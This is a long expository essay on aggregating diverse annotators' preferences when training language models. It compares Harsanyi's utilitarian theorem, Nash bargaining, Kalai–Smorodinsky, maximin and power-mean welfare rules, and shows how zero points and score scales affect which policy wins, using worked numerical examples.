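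Harsanyi's second reply was that the first person is the lucky one only because of an earlier "great lottery of life", in which either of them could have ended up in that position. Once we count that lottery, he argued, both people have already had their fair chance and a further coin toss adds nothing. Mongin and Pivato think one can resist this argument by denying that lotteries over who you are and lotteries over what happens to you should follow the same axioms.

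Siding with Diamond on the coin toss requires rejecting even a slightly weaker principle than expected utility. Mongin and Pivato replace expected utility with statewise dominance, under which two lotteries are equally good if their results are equally good however the uncertainty turns out. An observer who treats the two people symmetrically considers it equally good for either to get the benefit. Whichever way the coin lands, the result is then as good as giving the benefit to the first person, so tossing the coin is no better than giving it to that person outright.

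In 1992, Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal worked out what could replace the independence axiom for the observer. They kept the Pareto principle and expected utility for individuals, but assumed that when the observer is indifferent between two options and people disagree about which is better, the observer prefers to randomise between them. With a further symmetry condition, the observer's welfare function becomes quadratic in people's utilities and can include the product of two people's utilities. For two groups with equal weights, the policy-level Nash product has this form, so it violates independence but still satisfies Epstein and Segal's conditions.

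Commenters on the LessWrong post raised similar cases. In one, six people all want an indivisible slice of pie and roll a die for it. In another, one agent wants to turn the universe into paperclips and the other wants staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. A 50–50 lottery is better for both than fighting, but an AI that just makes paperclips leaves the other agent worse off than if they had fought. Another commenter suggested that the agents toss the coin first and then build an AI with whichever goal wins. That AI would satisfy the axioms, but as someone pointed out in reply, it would not embody the agents' joint preferences, because they would have settled the fair outcome themselves before building it.

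How much a coin toss is worth also depends on how often the situation comes up. Mongin and Pivato report an example from Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico in which one option gives two people (3, 1) for certain and the other gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal chances. The second gives each person an expected 2, but one of them always ends up with nothing. Adler and Sanchirico prefer the first and think policymakers should aim for "the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects". That is persuasive for a single decision with lasting effects. But a language model may answer the same question thousands of times. If it tosses a coin each time, each group gets its preferred answer about half the time, so the groups are treated equally in the answers they get as well as in their chances beforehand.

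### Do these utilities measure well-being?

Sen's other objections concern what the theorem adds up. Utilitarians want to add well-being, whereas von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe how people choose between gambles. Suppose two annotators both feel that a compromise is halfway between their worst and best responses. One would swap it for a 50% chance of the best response and otherwise the worst, so its utility is 0.5. The other is cautious and would demand an 80% chance, so its utility is 0.8. A sum of utilities counts the compromise as much better for the cautious annotator, although it does both the same amount of good.

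John Weymark developed this criticism and summarises it in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) as the claim that expected-utility theory is ordinal, so it represents only the order of a person's preferences. On this view, Harsanyi's conclusion requires utilities whose differences are meaningful. For example, if all the utilities are positive, cubing each lottery's utility keeps the lotteries in the same order, but a lottery's value can no longer be found by averaging the cubed utilities of its outcomes.

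Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show what follows if utility and well-being differ. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of 4.47, while one person with 10 and another with none have 3.16. Maximising total utility favours the equal split, even though total well-being is the same. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism, because it gives priority to people who are worse off. The theorem therefore links attitudes to inequality with attitudes to risk. Utilitarianism follows only if we also assume that a gamble is better for someone exactly when it offers more expected well-being. It is hard to believe the implication that a person would have no reason to turn down a 50–50 gamble that either doubles their well-being or wipes it out.

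*A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* defends Harsanyi by arguing that before decision theory, "well-being" probably didn't refer to one precise quantity. People could say which of two outcomes was better for someone, but had no settled way to say by how much. Greaves, who wrote the paper, concludes that Harsanyi was free to use choices between gambles to define how much better one outcome was, and she calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". Mongin and Pivato take a position in between. They think Sen showed that the axioms don't guarantee that utilities measure welfare, not that utilities fail to measure it, and that further axioms could provide the guarantee.

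Language models raise a more basic problem, because reward scores don't come from choices between gambles. The size of the gap between two scores reflects how consistently people chose one response over the other. If an annotator's utility is a curved function of the score, then averaging the score over a policy's responses gives the wrong value for the policy, and the theorem no longer supports adding the scores. Greaves's defence applies to utilities that come from choices under risk, so it doesn't solve this problem.

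Sen also objected that the weights depend on the particular utilities being added, whereas a utilitarian would fix them in advance. Mongin responds with a version of the theorem in which the observer needs a rule for every possible set of individual utilities. He adds the condition that the social ranking of two lotteries depends only on people's utilities for those two. The same weights then apply to every set of utilities. Mongin concludes that this answers at least one of Sen's major objections but leaves several questions of interpretation open.

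This version also shows what the theorem assumes about comparing people's utilities. D'Aspremont and Mongin prove that once social rankings depend only on utilities, the independence axiom is equivalent to an invariance condition. The ranking must stay the same if we add a different constant to each person's utilities or multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number. So a weighted sum requires people's utilities to share a unit but not a zero point. It therefore suits Bradley–Terry scores, whose zero is arbitrary, better than the Nash product or maximin does.

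### When annotators disagree about the facts

The argument so far assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. The chance that a policy gives response A is the same for all annotators, but they may disagree about what will happen if a user follows the advice in that response. Leonard Savage extended expected-utility theory to such cases by deriving both a person's utilities and their subjective probabilities from their choices. Harsanyi's theorem no longer holds in this setting. Mongin proved in 1995 that if two people and the observer all satisfy Savage's axioms, the Pareto principle holds, and the two people agree on the ranking of at least one pair of options, then they can have different utilities only if their probabilities are identical.

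The observer has to use one probability for each possible state of the world, but a weighted sum of two people's expected utilities contains two, one from each person. If both people's utilities and probabilities differ, no single set of social probabilities and utilities can match that sum for every option. Mongin and Pivato add that weakening Savage's main axiom doesn't avoid the problem, because statewise dominance is enough to cause it.

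An example adapted from theirs shows what goes wrong. A response recommends a new housing law. One group of annotators sides with tenants and thinks there is a 60% chance that the law will help tenants at landlords' expense. The other group sides with landlords and thinks there is a 60% chance that it will do the opposite. Each group values a win for its side at 20 and a loss at −25, so each expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = 2 and prefers the response to a neutral one worth 0. But one side must lose, so the total is −5 either way. The groups agree only because their opposing values and opposing beliefs cancel out, which Mongin calls spurious unanimity.

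A reward model can't detect this, because it treats the response as a final outcome. The theorem still holds for lotteries over responses, but the utilities in the sum already contain the annotators' beliefs. According to Mongin and Pivato, Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse have argued that the problem is general, because an outcome in one description is an uncertain prospect in a more detailed one.

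Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed respecting unanimity only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. The observer's utilities are then a weighted sum of people's utilities, and the observer's probabilities are a separate weighted average of their probabilities. This avoids the problem in the housing example, but averaging beliefs can throw away information. Suppose two people initially consider three possibilities 49%, 2% and 49% likely. One then learns that the third is false, and the other that the first is false. Together they know that the second is true, but the average of their new probabilities for it is only 4%.

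Replying to a commenter who raised these results, the LessWrong post's author suggested that an AI could use its own, more accurate probabilities and ask what people would want if they knew them. For RLHF, that would mean establishing a response's likely effects before asking annotators how much they value them. This seems workable for medical or technical advice, where evidence can often settle what will happen. Experts, like annotators, may disagree about the housing law's effects, and the developer would have to decide whose forecast to use.

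## What do Nash bargaining and maximin do differently?

Harsanyi's theorem combines preferences from an outside observer's standpoint and does not determine the weights. Bargaining theory starts from what the parties themselves could agree on, given what each would get without an agreement. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) reduced a negotiation between two people to the set of utility pairs they can reach together and the pair they get if they fail to agree, which serves as the zero point.

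The set must be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two reachable points stays inside it. Negotiators can ensure this by tossing coins to choose between agreements, and a language model can by varying its answers. The set must also be bounded, include its edges and contain at least one point better than the zero point for both parties. In the running example, the useless response O (0, 0) is the zero point, and adding it to the triangle of A (1, 0), B (0, 1) and C (0.6, 0.6) gives a quadrilateral.

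### Four axioms and a product

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one point from every such problem. Nash imposed four conditions on it, which Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, states in their modern form:

- Pareto optimality: no reachable point is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
- Symmetry: if swapping the parties leaves the problem unchanged, they gain equally.
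- Scale invariance: multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, makes no difference to the agreement.
- Contraction independence: if some points disappear but the solution is still reachable, it remains the solution. Nash's condition also goes by the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

Only one rule satisfies all four, and it maximises (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities and d₁ and d₂ are their zero points.

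Nash's proof is short. We set the zero point to (0, 0), find the reachable point with the highest product of utilities, and rescale each party's utilities so that this point becomes (1, 1). No reachable point can now have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, convexity would let us take a short step towards it from (1, 1), which would raise the product above its maximum of 1. The whole set therefore lies on one side of the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, and we can enclose it in a square that has one side on that line and treats the parties symmetrically. If the entire square were reachable, Pareto optimality and symmetry would leave only (1, 1). By contraction independence, cutting the square back to the original set doesn't change the answer. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that we can replace the assumption of Pareto optimality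 with the requirement that both parties do better than the zero point.

Nash illustrated the rule with two people, Bill and Jack, who can swap goods but have no money. The product of their gains is highest when Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill then gains 12 and Jack gains 5 on Nash's scales, which are arbitrary. Doubling all of Jack's numbers wouldn't change which swap has the highest product. On the original scales, the sum of their gains would be higher if Bill traded only the book for the same three things, but then Bill would gain 18 and Jack would gain nothing.

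Without the symmetry axiom, the parties' gains can have different exponents, which Kıbrıs interprets as bargaining power. Headcount weights don't require us to drop symmetry, though. If each of the 100 annotators is a party with the same exponent, the product contains 70 equal gains for the majority and 30 for the minority, and maximising it is the same as maximising

(majority's gain)^0.7 × (minority's gain)^0.3.

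If the two groups are the parties instead, symmetry gives them equal exponents and the solution is C, so choosing who counts as a party is a way of choosing weights.

### Where (0.7, 0.45) comes from

Suppose a policy gives C with probability s and A otherwise. The majority's utility is then 1 − 0.4s and the minority's is 0.6s. The logarithm of the weighted product is

0.7 × ln(1 − 0.4s) + 0.3 × ln(0.6s).

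Its slope is zero at the peak, so 0.28 / (1 − 0.4s) = 0.3 / s. This gives s = 0.75 and the utilities (0.7, 0.45).

Unlike a weighted sum, the product isn't linear in s, so it can peak at a mixture. The LessWrong post *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* makes this point and describes Nash bargaining as a way for agents to agree on a policy rather than an action.

A shortcut for finding the Nash outcome follows from a result in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. The line through A and C, when extended, meets the axes at 1 for the majority and 1.5 for the minority. The Nash outcome on that line gives each group its weight times its end point, so the majority gets 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and the minority gets 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45. If A and B were the only useful responses, the line would end at 1 on both axes and the outcome would be (0.7, 0.3). The policy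 would then give A 70% of the time and B 30%, as if it drew an annotator at random and gave that person's favourite response.

### Equal shares of the best case, or equal gains

Critics have mostly attacked contraction independence. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced it with a monotonicity condition and kept Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance. These four axioms also lead to a unique solution. The monotonicity condition requires that if the reachable set grows without raising the most one party could get, the other party must not end up worse off.

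Their solution finds the most each party could gain without pushing anyone below the zero point. It then gives each party the same fraction of its own maximum, and makes that fraction as large as possible. In the running example each group could gain at most 1, so each receives 0.6 and the model always gives C. The egalitarian solution, which Ehud Kalai published in 1977, makes the gains themselves equal and as large as possible, which amounts to maximin applied to gains. Here it also gives C. Neither solution depends on how many annotators a group has.

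The Nash and egalitarian solutions respond differently to a change of scale. If we double all the minority's utilities, B is worth (0, 2) and C is worth (0.6, 1.2). The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky policies stay the same, but the egalitarian solution becomes (0.75, 0.75), which the policy reaches by giving C 62.5% of the time and A otherwise. On the old scale, the minority's utility falls from 0.6 to 0.375, because the doubling made the minority look better off than it was. Under the sum with headcount weights, the same doubling helps the minority by moving the choice from A to C. Kıbrıs notes that the egalitarian rule treats utilities as comparable between people, and therefore as more than representations of each person's preferences.

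| Rule | Same policy if one group's utilities double? | Same policy if an unused response disappears? | Can new responses make a group worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, fixed weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nash product | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Yes | No | Only if some group's best possible result changes |
| Egalitarian | No | Yes | No |

### From a bargain to a welfare function

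A bargaining solution selects one point, whereas a welfare function ranks all of them, and contraction independence connects the two. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) shows that if a solution is efficient and continuous and satisfies a version of this axiom for rules that allow ties, it always selects the top of a single fixed ranking of utility vectors. Scale invariance then determines the form of the ranking. Multiplying a person's gain by a constant adds a constant to its logarithm, so the ranking can depend only on differences between logarithms. The only rankings that fit are weighted sums of the logarithms of people's gains, and each such sum is the logarithm of a weighted Nash product.

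Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura had already turned the product into a welfare function for a whole society in 1979. Nobody in a society is negotiating, so they replaced the breakdown of talks with an "origin", one of the worst states imaginable for everyone. They ranked society's options by the product of people's gains over that state, each raised to an exponent. Requiring that the ranking not depend on which person receives which gain makes the exponents equal.

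Written as a sum of logarithms, the Nash product belongs to a family that also includes the weighted sum and maximin. If the weights w add up to 1 and u stands for gains over the zero point, the family is

M(u) = (w₁u₁^α + … + wₙuₙ^α)^(1/α).

With α = 1 this is the weighted sum. As α approaches 0 it becomes the weighted Nash product, and as α goes to minus infinity it becomes the lowest utility and the weights no longer matter. Mathematicians call these functions power means, and economists call them isoelastic welfare functions. Zhong and colleagues note that Bakker and colleagues used such functions in 2022 to fine-tune language models towards consensus. The table shows the best policy in the running example for five values of α.

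| α | How often the model gives C (otherwise A) | Majority's utility | Minority's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weighted sum) | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 54% | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| 0 (Nash product) | 75% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| −1 | 87% | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Minus infinity (maximin) | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The formula also explains why doubling the minority's utilities had opposite effects under the sum and the egalitarian rule. Doubling a group's gains is equivalent to multiplying its weight by 2^α, which doubles the weight when α is 1, shrinks it when α is negative, and leaves it unchanged when α is 0. The Nash product (α = 0) is therefore the only member of the family that needs no common unit across groups, although it still needs a zero point for each group.

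Maximin compares responses only by their lowest utility, so it can produce ties. Suppose the minority values two responses at 0.4 each, while the majority values one at 0.4 and the other at 0.9. Maximin ranks them equally. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest utilities, then the third-lowest, and so on, so it selects the response that the majority values at 0.9. No formula can express leximin as a single number to maximise, so a developer has to work in stages, first making the lowest utility as high as possible and then holding it there while raising the next.

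Leximin and maximin also accept any loss to better-off groups in exchange for the smallest gain to the worst-off group, as long as the others stay better off. Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, similarly objected that under Kaneko and Nakamura's function, a barely perceptible improvement for someone very badly off can outweigh enormous changes for other people. With equal exponents, for instance, raising one person's utility from 0.001 to 0.003 would justify cutting another's from 0.9 to 0.31. Learned reward functions make this worse because an estimation error of 0.002 hardly matters for a group with a gain of 0.5 but can decide the outcome when a group's gain is close to zero.

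### The Nash outcome is also a weighted sum

If we raise a group's utility by a small amount, the logarithm of the Nash product rises by that amount times the group's weight divided by its gain. At (0.7, 0.45), the rate is 0.7 / 0.7 = 1 for the majority and 0.3 / 0.45 = 2/3 for the minority. Now take these two rates as the weights in an ordinary sum:

majority's utility + 2/3 × minority's utility.

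This sum is 0.67 at B and 1 at A, at C and at every mixture of A and C, including the Nash outcome. No reachable policy scores above 1, so the Nash outcome maximises this weighted sum. Dividing the weights by their total gives 0.6 and 0.4, the weights that produced one of the two ties found earlier.

The same holds on any convex set, for the reason given in Nash's proof. If another point had a higher sum under these weights, a short step towards it would raise the product. Every Pareto-optimal point on a convex set, including C, which maximin selects, maximises some weighted sum, though one of the weights may be zero.

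So defenders of Harsanyi's weighted sum and defenders of bargaining can accept the same policy but disagree about whether to fix the weights in advance or let them depend on the available options. When A and B are the only useful responses, the Nash outcome is (0.7, 0.3) and the implied weights are equal. Adding C raises the minority's gain to 0.45 and lowers its weight to two thirds of the majority's. A unit of the minority's utility therefore counts for less under the Nash product when the minority is already doing well, while under a fixed-weight sum it counts the same whatever responses are available.

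With the implied weights, the Nash outcome maximizes the weighted sum, but so does every other mixture of A and C, so the sum can't be used to choose among them. The same thing happens when two people whose utility rises in proportion to money divide a dollar. The equal-weight sum is the same for every division, while the Nash product is largest when each person gets 50 cents.

Rescaling can also make the Nash outcome best under both the sum and maximin. If we divide the majority's utilities by 0.7 and the minority's by 0.45, the Nash outcome becomes (1, 1). No reachable policy has a headcount-weighted sum above 1 on the new scale, so none can give both groups more than 1. The Nash outcome is therefore best under both rules. But we have to solve the bargaining problem first to find this scale.

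### Adding and removing responses

If B becomes unavailable, the Nash outcome stays at (0.7, 0.45) and maximin still selects C, since neither policy used B. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution didn't use B either, but removing B lowers the most the minority could get from 1 to 0.6. This shifts the solution from (0.6, 0.6) to about (0.71, 0.43), leaving the minority worse off.

That may be reasonable, because if C was a compromise between two equally strong claims, one of those claims is now weaker. Nakada and Nakamura quote the economist William Thomson, who asks of changes skewed against one person, "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?" The answer depends on whether a group's claim should rest on what it could have had or only on what it gets. Basing claims on what a group could have had is awkward for language models, because a group's best possible result depends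 on which responses happened to be in the pool.

Under the Nash product, a group can end up worse off when the model learns to give a new response, even if neither group's best possible result changes. Suppose two groups have equal weights, and the available responses give them utilities of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.67, 0.67). The Nash product selects the compromise, (0.67, 0.67). Adding a response with utilities of (0.5, 1) changes the selection, because its product is 0.5 and the compromise's is about 0.45. The first group's utility then drops from 0.67 to 0.5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution still selects the compromise.

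Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, uses this case to study how far apart the solutions can get. With equal weights and both parties' utilities scaled from 0 to 1, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky points can be at most 0.372 apart, and this example reaches that maximum. An unweighted sum can be 0.707 away from either when the responses are worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, ε) for a tiny ε. The sum then gives the first party everything, while the other two solutions end up close to an even split. Choosing between a sum and a bargaining solution can therefore matter much more than choosing between the two bargaining solutions.

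A response that nobody wants can still change the result if it moves the zero point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker torn between two moral views, one that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. The values under the two views are (10, 10) for cash transfers to poor communities, (20, 0) for vegan leaflets and (15, 9) for eradicating a disease. A fourth proposal, injecting huge numbers of rats with random chemicals, is worth (−50, 0).

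Suppose the views have equal weight and each view's zero point is its lowest value among the proposals. Adding the rat research lowers the first view's zero point from 10 to −50, and the option with the highest Nash product changes from disease eradication to cash transfers. An equal-weight sum makes the same switch if we first rescale each view's values to run from 0 to 1 across all the proposals. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose setting the zero point or the scale without counting any option that every view rates below the same alternative. Without such a precaution, one abusive response in a model's pool could change which of the acceptable responses it gives.

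### Would the annotators agree?

One argument for the Nash product is that self-interested negotiators would arrive at it. Kıbrıs describes a model in which two people take turns proposing how to divide something until one of them accepts. Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986 that as both people become more patient, their agreement approaches the Nash solution. This argument doesn't support a headcount-weighted sum in the running example, because the sum leaves the minority with nothing and so no reason to take part.

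Annotators don't negotiate, and most couldn't stop a model from being released, so any agreement between them is hypothetical. Its terms depend on the zero point. Suppose two people can divide a dollar if they agree, and one of them can destroy $20 of the other's money if they don't. Maximizing the Nash product gives the whole dollar to the person making the threat, because the other person's gain includes the $20 they keep. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the threatener about 95 cents.

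Annotators can't make threats like that, but a developer can produce the same effect by setting the zero point badly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work out when a party with very little weight gets exactly what it wants. Suppose 99 annotators value response A at 1 and response B at 0, and the hundredth values A at 0 and B at 1. If the zero point is −100 for the 99 and 0 for the hundredth, the policy with the highest Nash product always gives B.

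Bargaining can also preserve an unfair starting point. If the zero point is what the current model does, and the current model always gives A, then any change that helps the minority makes the majority worse off. The bargaining solutions therefore all leave the model as it is, while an equal-weight sum would switch to C.

People who dislike risk also do worse. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union negotiates with a candidate country over a tariff between 0 and 1, and the candidate wants it high. If both sides' utilities are linear in the tariff, the Nash solution is 0.5. If the candidate's utility is instead the square root of the tariff, which makes the candidate risk-averse, the Nash solution falls to 0.33 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to 0.38. It is hard to see why a cautious annotator should have less say in how a model behaves, though this may be how real negotiations work.

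The most serious problem with Nash bargaining, which maximin shares, as the earlier two-choice example showed, is that the result depends on whether the rule settles decisions separately or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone with equal confidence in two moral theories who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. For each theory, the stakes are high in one choice and low in the other. Applying the Nash rule to each choice separately gives a coin toss both times, and each theory's expected score is 0. Applying it to both choices together settles each one in favor of the theory with more at stake, and both theories score 9 out of a possible 10. A sum with fixed weights gives the same answer either way when values add up across choices.

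This is another reason to apply the rule to a whole policy instead of to each prompt. Unlike a person, who can't consider every future decision at once, a developer can do this in principle, but they still have to choose what to include. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, another LessWrong post, argues that a bargain can look efficient only because the model left out better deals. In its example, Alice and Bob split some tokens, though both would do better if Bob took them all and paid Alice. Annotators can't pay one another, but concessions on different prompts can serve a similar purpose.

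Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer maximising a weighted sum on a suitably normalised scale. Besides the problem of separate decisions, they object that the Nash product treats a compromise and a coin toss between extremes as equally good if their expected utilities are the same. They doubt that someone who wants to divide a charitable budget between two causes would be just as happy to toss a coin for all of it. As with Diamond's coin toss, repetition makes this objection less troubling for a language model. Their preferred sum depends on the scale, so someone has to decide how one group's units compare with another's, and avoiding that decision is the main advantage of the Nash product.

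## How are annotators' scores put on a common scale?

A weighted sum needs scores in a common unit, and the Nash product needs a zero point for each set of scores, but ordinary preference data provide neither. If a developer fits a separate reward model to each group's labels, the models' scores can't be compared directly, because their zero points are arbitrary and their spread depends partly on how carefully each group answered.

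### What comparisons leave open

A group's labels can determine its Bradley–Terry scores only up to an added constant. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that even this requires the comparisons to be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any response to any other. Annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt, so no chain links one prompt to another, and each prompt could have its own constant. A policy doesn't affect which prompts it receives, so only the average of these constants enters its expected utility, and a policy-level rule needs just one zero point per group.

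Chains of wins can also break within a prompt. If majority members always choose A over C and C over B, no chain leads from B back to A. Widening the gaps between the scores then always improves the fit, so the scores never converge and we can learn only the order from the labels. We can recover the utilities 1, 0.6 and 0 only if people sometimes choose the response they like less.

How consistently annotators choose sets the scale of their fitted scores. In the model of noisy choice used earlier, the fitted gap between two responses is the gap in utility multiplied by η, which measures how reliably people choose. Suppose the majority's annotators work quickly, with η = 2.3, and the minority's work carefully, with η = 4.6. The majority's annotators then choose their favourite response over their least favourite 91% of the time, and the minority's do so 99% of the time. Both groups care equally,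 but the minority's fitted scores are twice as spread out. A sum weighted by headcount therefore gives the majority only 54% of the total weight and selects C instead of A. Maximin would instead take utility from the careful group, because its members would look better off than they are.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) studies what happens when reliability also varies from pair to pair, since a subtle error is harder to notice than a broken sentence. In one example, the true rewards of three responses are 2, 1 and 0. Annotators choose the best response over each of the others 60% of the time, and the middle one over the worst 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but the fitted scores put the middle response first. This is Borda's rule again, because the middle response wins 64% of its comparisons on average and the best one wins 60%.

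More labels of the same kind won't solve the problem. Xing proves that any scores that rank each pair as the majority does are compatible with the labels, given some pattern of attention. If annotators may also lean towards a familiar format or the response shown first, any scores at all are compatible. A 50–50 split could therefore mean that a group doesn't care or that its members missed an important difference. Xing also found cycles too large to be sampling noise in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. Either uneven attention or disagreement between voters could explain them.

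Ratings contain more information than comparisons, but they don't provide a common scale either. *PEBS* (2026) describes annotators who compress or stretch a 0-to-100 scale, or start from different baselines. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a dataset of clinicians' judgments about mental healthcare, estimates an offset and a slope for each annotator and leaves them out of the final probabilities. That makes sense if the clinicians are all trying to judge the same thing. When annotators have conflicting interests, a steep slope may mean that someone cares more, and removing it treats everyone as caring equally.

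All of this assumes that the developer knows which group each label came from. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that without this information, pairwise preferences can't identify the mix of annotator types, and the developer needs rankings of three or more responses. Halpern and colleagues' more optimistic result about two comparisons per annotator depends on the extra assumptions mentioned earlier.

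### Which comparisons each rule needs

Economists define comparability by which changes to people's utility numbers would lose no real information. A welfare function should rank outcomes the same way before and after such a change. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) lists the functions that meet this requirement, drawing on Kevin Roberts's 1980 work. It also requires that the function work for any utilities, respect unanimous preferences, treat people alike, and rank two outcomes using only people's utilities for those two.

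| What we can compare between people | Changes that lose no information | Welfare functions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A different unit and starting point for each person | None |
| Units | The same change of unit for everyone, but different starting points | Sum |
| Levels | Any increasing transformation, if it is the same for everyone | Lowest or highest utility |
| Units and levels | The same change of unit and starting point for everyone | Sum, lowest or highest utility |
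| Units, levels and distance from a true zero | The same change of unit for everyone | All of these, sums of powers, and the Nash product |

As the previous section showed, the Nash product doesn't need a common unit, though it appears only in the last row, which assumes one. This placement makes it look like the most demanding rule. The list has no row for people who each have a zero point but use different units. Nakada and Nakamura's result covers that case, and only weighted Nash products satisfy its conditions.

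Nash could start from utilities with no common unit or starting point because his solution uses a third outcome, the one that follows if talks fail, to compare two agreements. This is consistent with the first row, where no welfare function passes, because the last of Berdoz and Wattenhofer's requirements rules out using a third outcome in this way.

Maximin needs only comparable levels when it compares single responses, but it also needs a common unit when it compares policies that mix them. Suppose the majority is as well off with A as the minority is with B, and the two groups are equally badly off with each other's favourite. These two comparisons of levels put both groups on the same scale from 0 to 1, which gives them a common unit.

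### What adding a constant does

A weighted sum selects the same policy whatever constants we add to the rewards, but the Nash product can change completely. Suppose we add c to every reward in the running example. With headcount weights, the best policy now maximises

0.7 × ln(majority's utility + c) + 0.3 × ln(minority's utility + c).

On the edge between A and C, the minority's original utility is 0.45 − 0.25c, where c is the constant added. Even though no annotator has changed a label, adding 1 moves the outcome from (0.7, 0.45) to about (0.87, 0.2), and the model gives C a third of the time instead of three quarters. When c is 1.8 or more, the minority gets nothing, so adding 2 gives (1, 0), the same outcome as the weighted sum.

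This happens because the product responds to proportional gains. Raising the minority's utility from 0.1 to 0.6 multiplies it by six, but after we add 2, the same gain is from 2.1 to 2.6, an increase of only 24%. As the constant grows, the logarithm becomes almost a straight line over the relevant range, so the Nash product gives nearly the same outcome as the weighted sum. Subtracting a constant has the opposite effect. With c = −0.5, the outcome is about (0.62, 0.58), close to the maximin outcome.

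Zhong and colleagues have to fix this constant to use the Nash product. They model each group's reward as θ·φ + C₀, where φ is a list of features of the prompt and response and θ contains the group's weights for those features. They limit the size of θ to B and the size of φ to L, so θ·φ lies between −BL and BL. They require C₀ to be greater than BL so that every value is positive. They point out that C₀ cancels from every comparison and warn that different choices of C₀ may lead to different best policies.

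The condition sets a lower bound on C₀ but no upper bound. If the limits in our example allowed rewards from −1 to 1, C₀ would have to exceed 1, and with headcount weights the minority would get less than 0.2. Zhong and colleagues use equal weights, under which C is best here for any positive constant. Their theorems show how close the learned policy comes to the best one for a given C₀, so a developer can't use them to choose C₀.

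Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, avoid this problem with a different family of rules. They score each response by

(1/α) × ln(average over annotators of exp(α × reward)).

As α approaches 0, this score becomes the average reward, and as α goes to minus infinity, it becomes the lowest reward. Adding 2 to everyone's rewards adds 2 to every score, so the choice stays the same. Park and colleagues call this translation independence. They contrast it with the scale independence of Zhong and colleagues' rules, where multiplying everyone's rewards by the same number doesn't change the choice.

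Park and colleagues' rules lack scale independence, so rescaling all the rewards can change the winner. With α = −1, C beats A by 0.60 to 0.58, but if we halve all the rewards, A beats C by 0.32 to 0.30. The rewards could halve just because all the annotators answered less consistently.

Translation independence also holds only when the same constant is added to everyone's rewards, but separately fitted reward models each have their own constant. Adding 1 to the minority's rewards alone raises A's score to 1 and C's to only 0.81, so A wins. For the Nash product, Park and colleagues mention subtracting each person's lowest reward before multiplying. This cancels the constants, but it makes each person's lowest reward the zero point, and the developer should have a reason for that choice.

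### Choosing a zero point

The zero point is a fallback. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) observes that designers of learning systems have to specify this fallback but usually leave it implicit. Annotators have no obvious fallback, but a developer could use the reference model's behaviour, each group's worst policy or a refusal to answer. The table shows the Nash outcome for each of these fallbacks in the running example, with headcount weights and some invented values.

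| Zero point | Its value to majority and minority | Nash outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's worst policy | (0, 0) | (0.70, 0.45) |
| The same, after adding an abusive response worth −1 to everyone | (−1, −1) | (0.87, 0.20) |
| A reference model that gives A, B and C equally often | (0.53, 0.53) | (0.61, 0.58) |
| A reference model that gives A 80% of the time and B 20% | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.85, 0.23) |
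| Refusal, which both groups dislike equally | (0.20, 0.20) | (0.67, 0.50) |
| Refusal, which the minority minds less | (0.20, 0.40) | (0.60, 0.60) |

The worst policy is the hardest of the three to estimate, because reward models are least reliable for strange, terrible responses that annotators have rarely seen. Using it also gives those responses a lot of influence. Adding one abusive response that the model would never give has the same effect as adding 1 to every reward, and reduces the minority's utility by more than half. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's precaution would prevent this by ignoring any option that everyone ranks below some other option.

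The reference model is easier to measure. A developer can sample its responses, average each group's scores for them, and subtract that average, which also removes the unknown constant. Under the Nash product, neither group can then end up worse off than before training. The drawback, as noted earlier, is that bargaining can preserve an unfair starting point, and the two rows for the reference model show how closely the outcome follows it. (Park and colleagues subtract the reference model's score too, but only after combining the annotators' rewards, so this doesn't give each annotator a zero point.)

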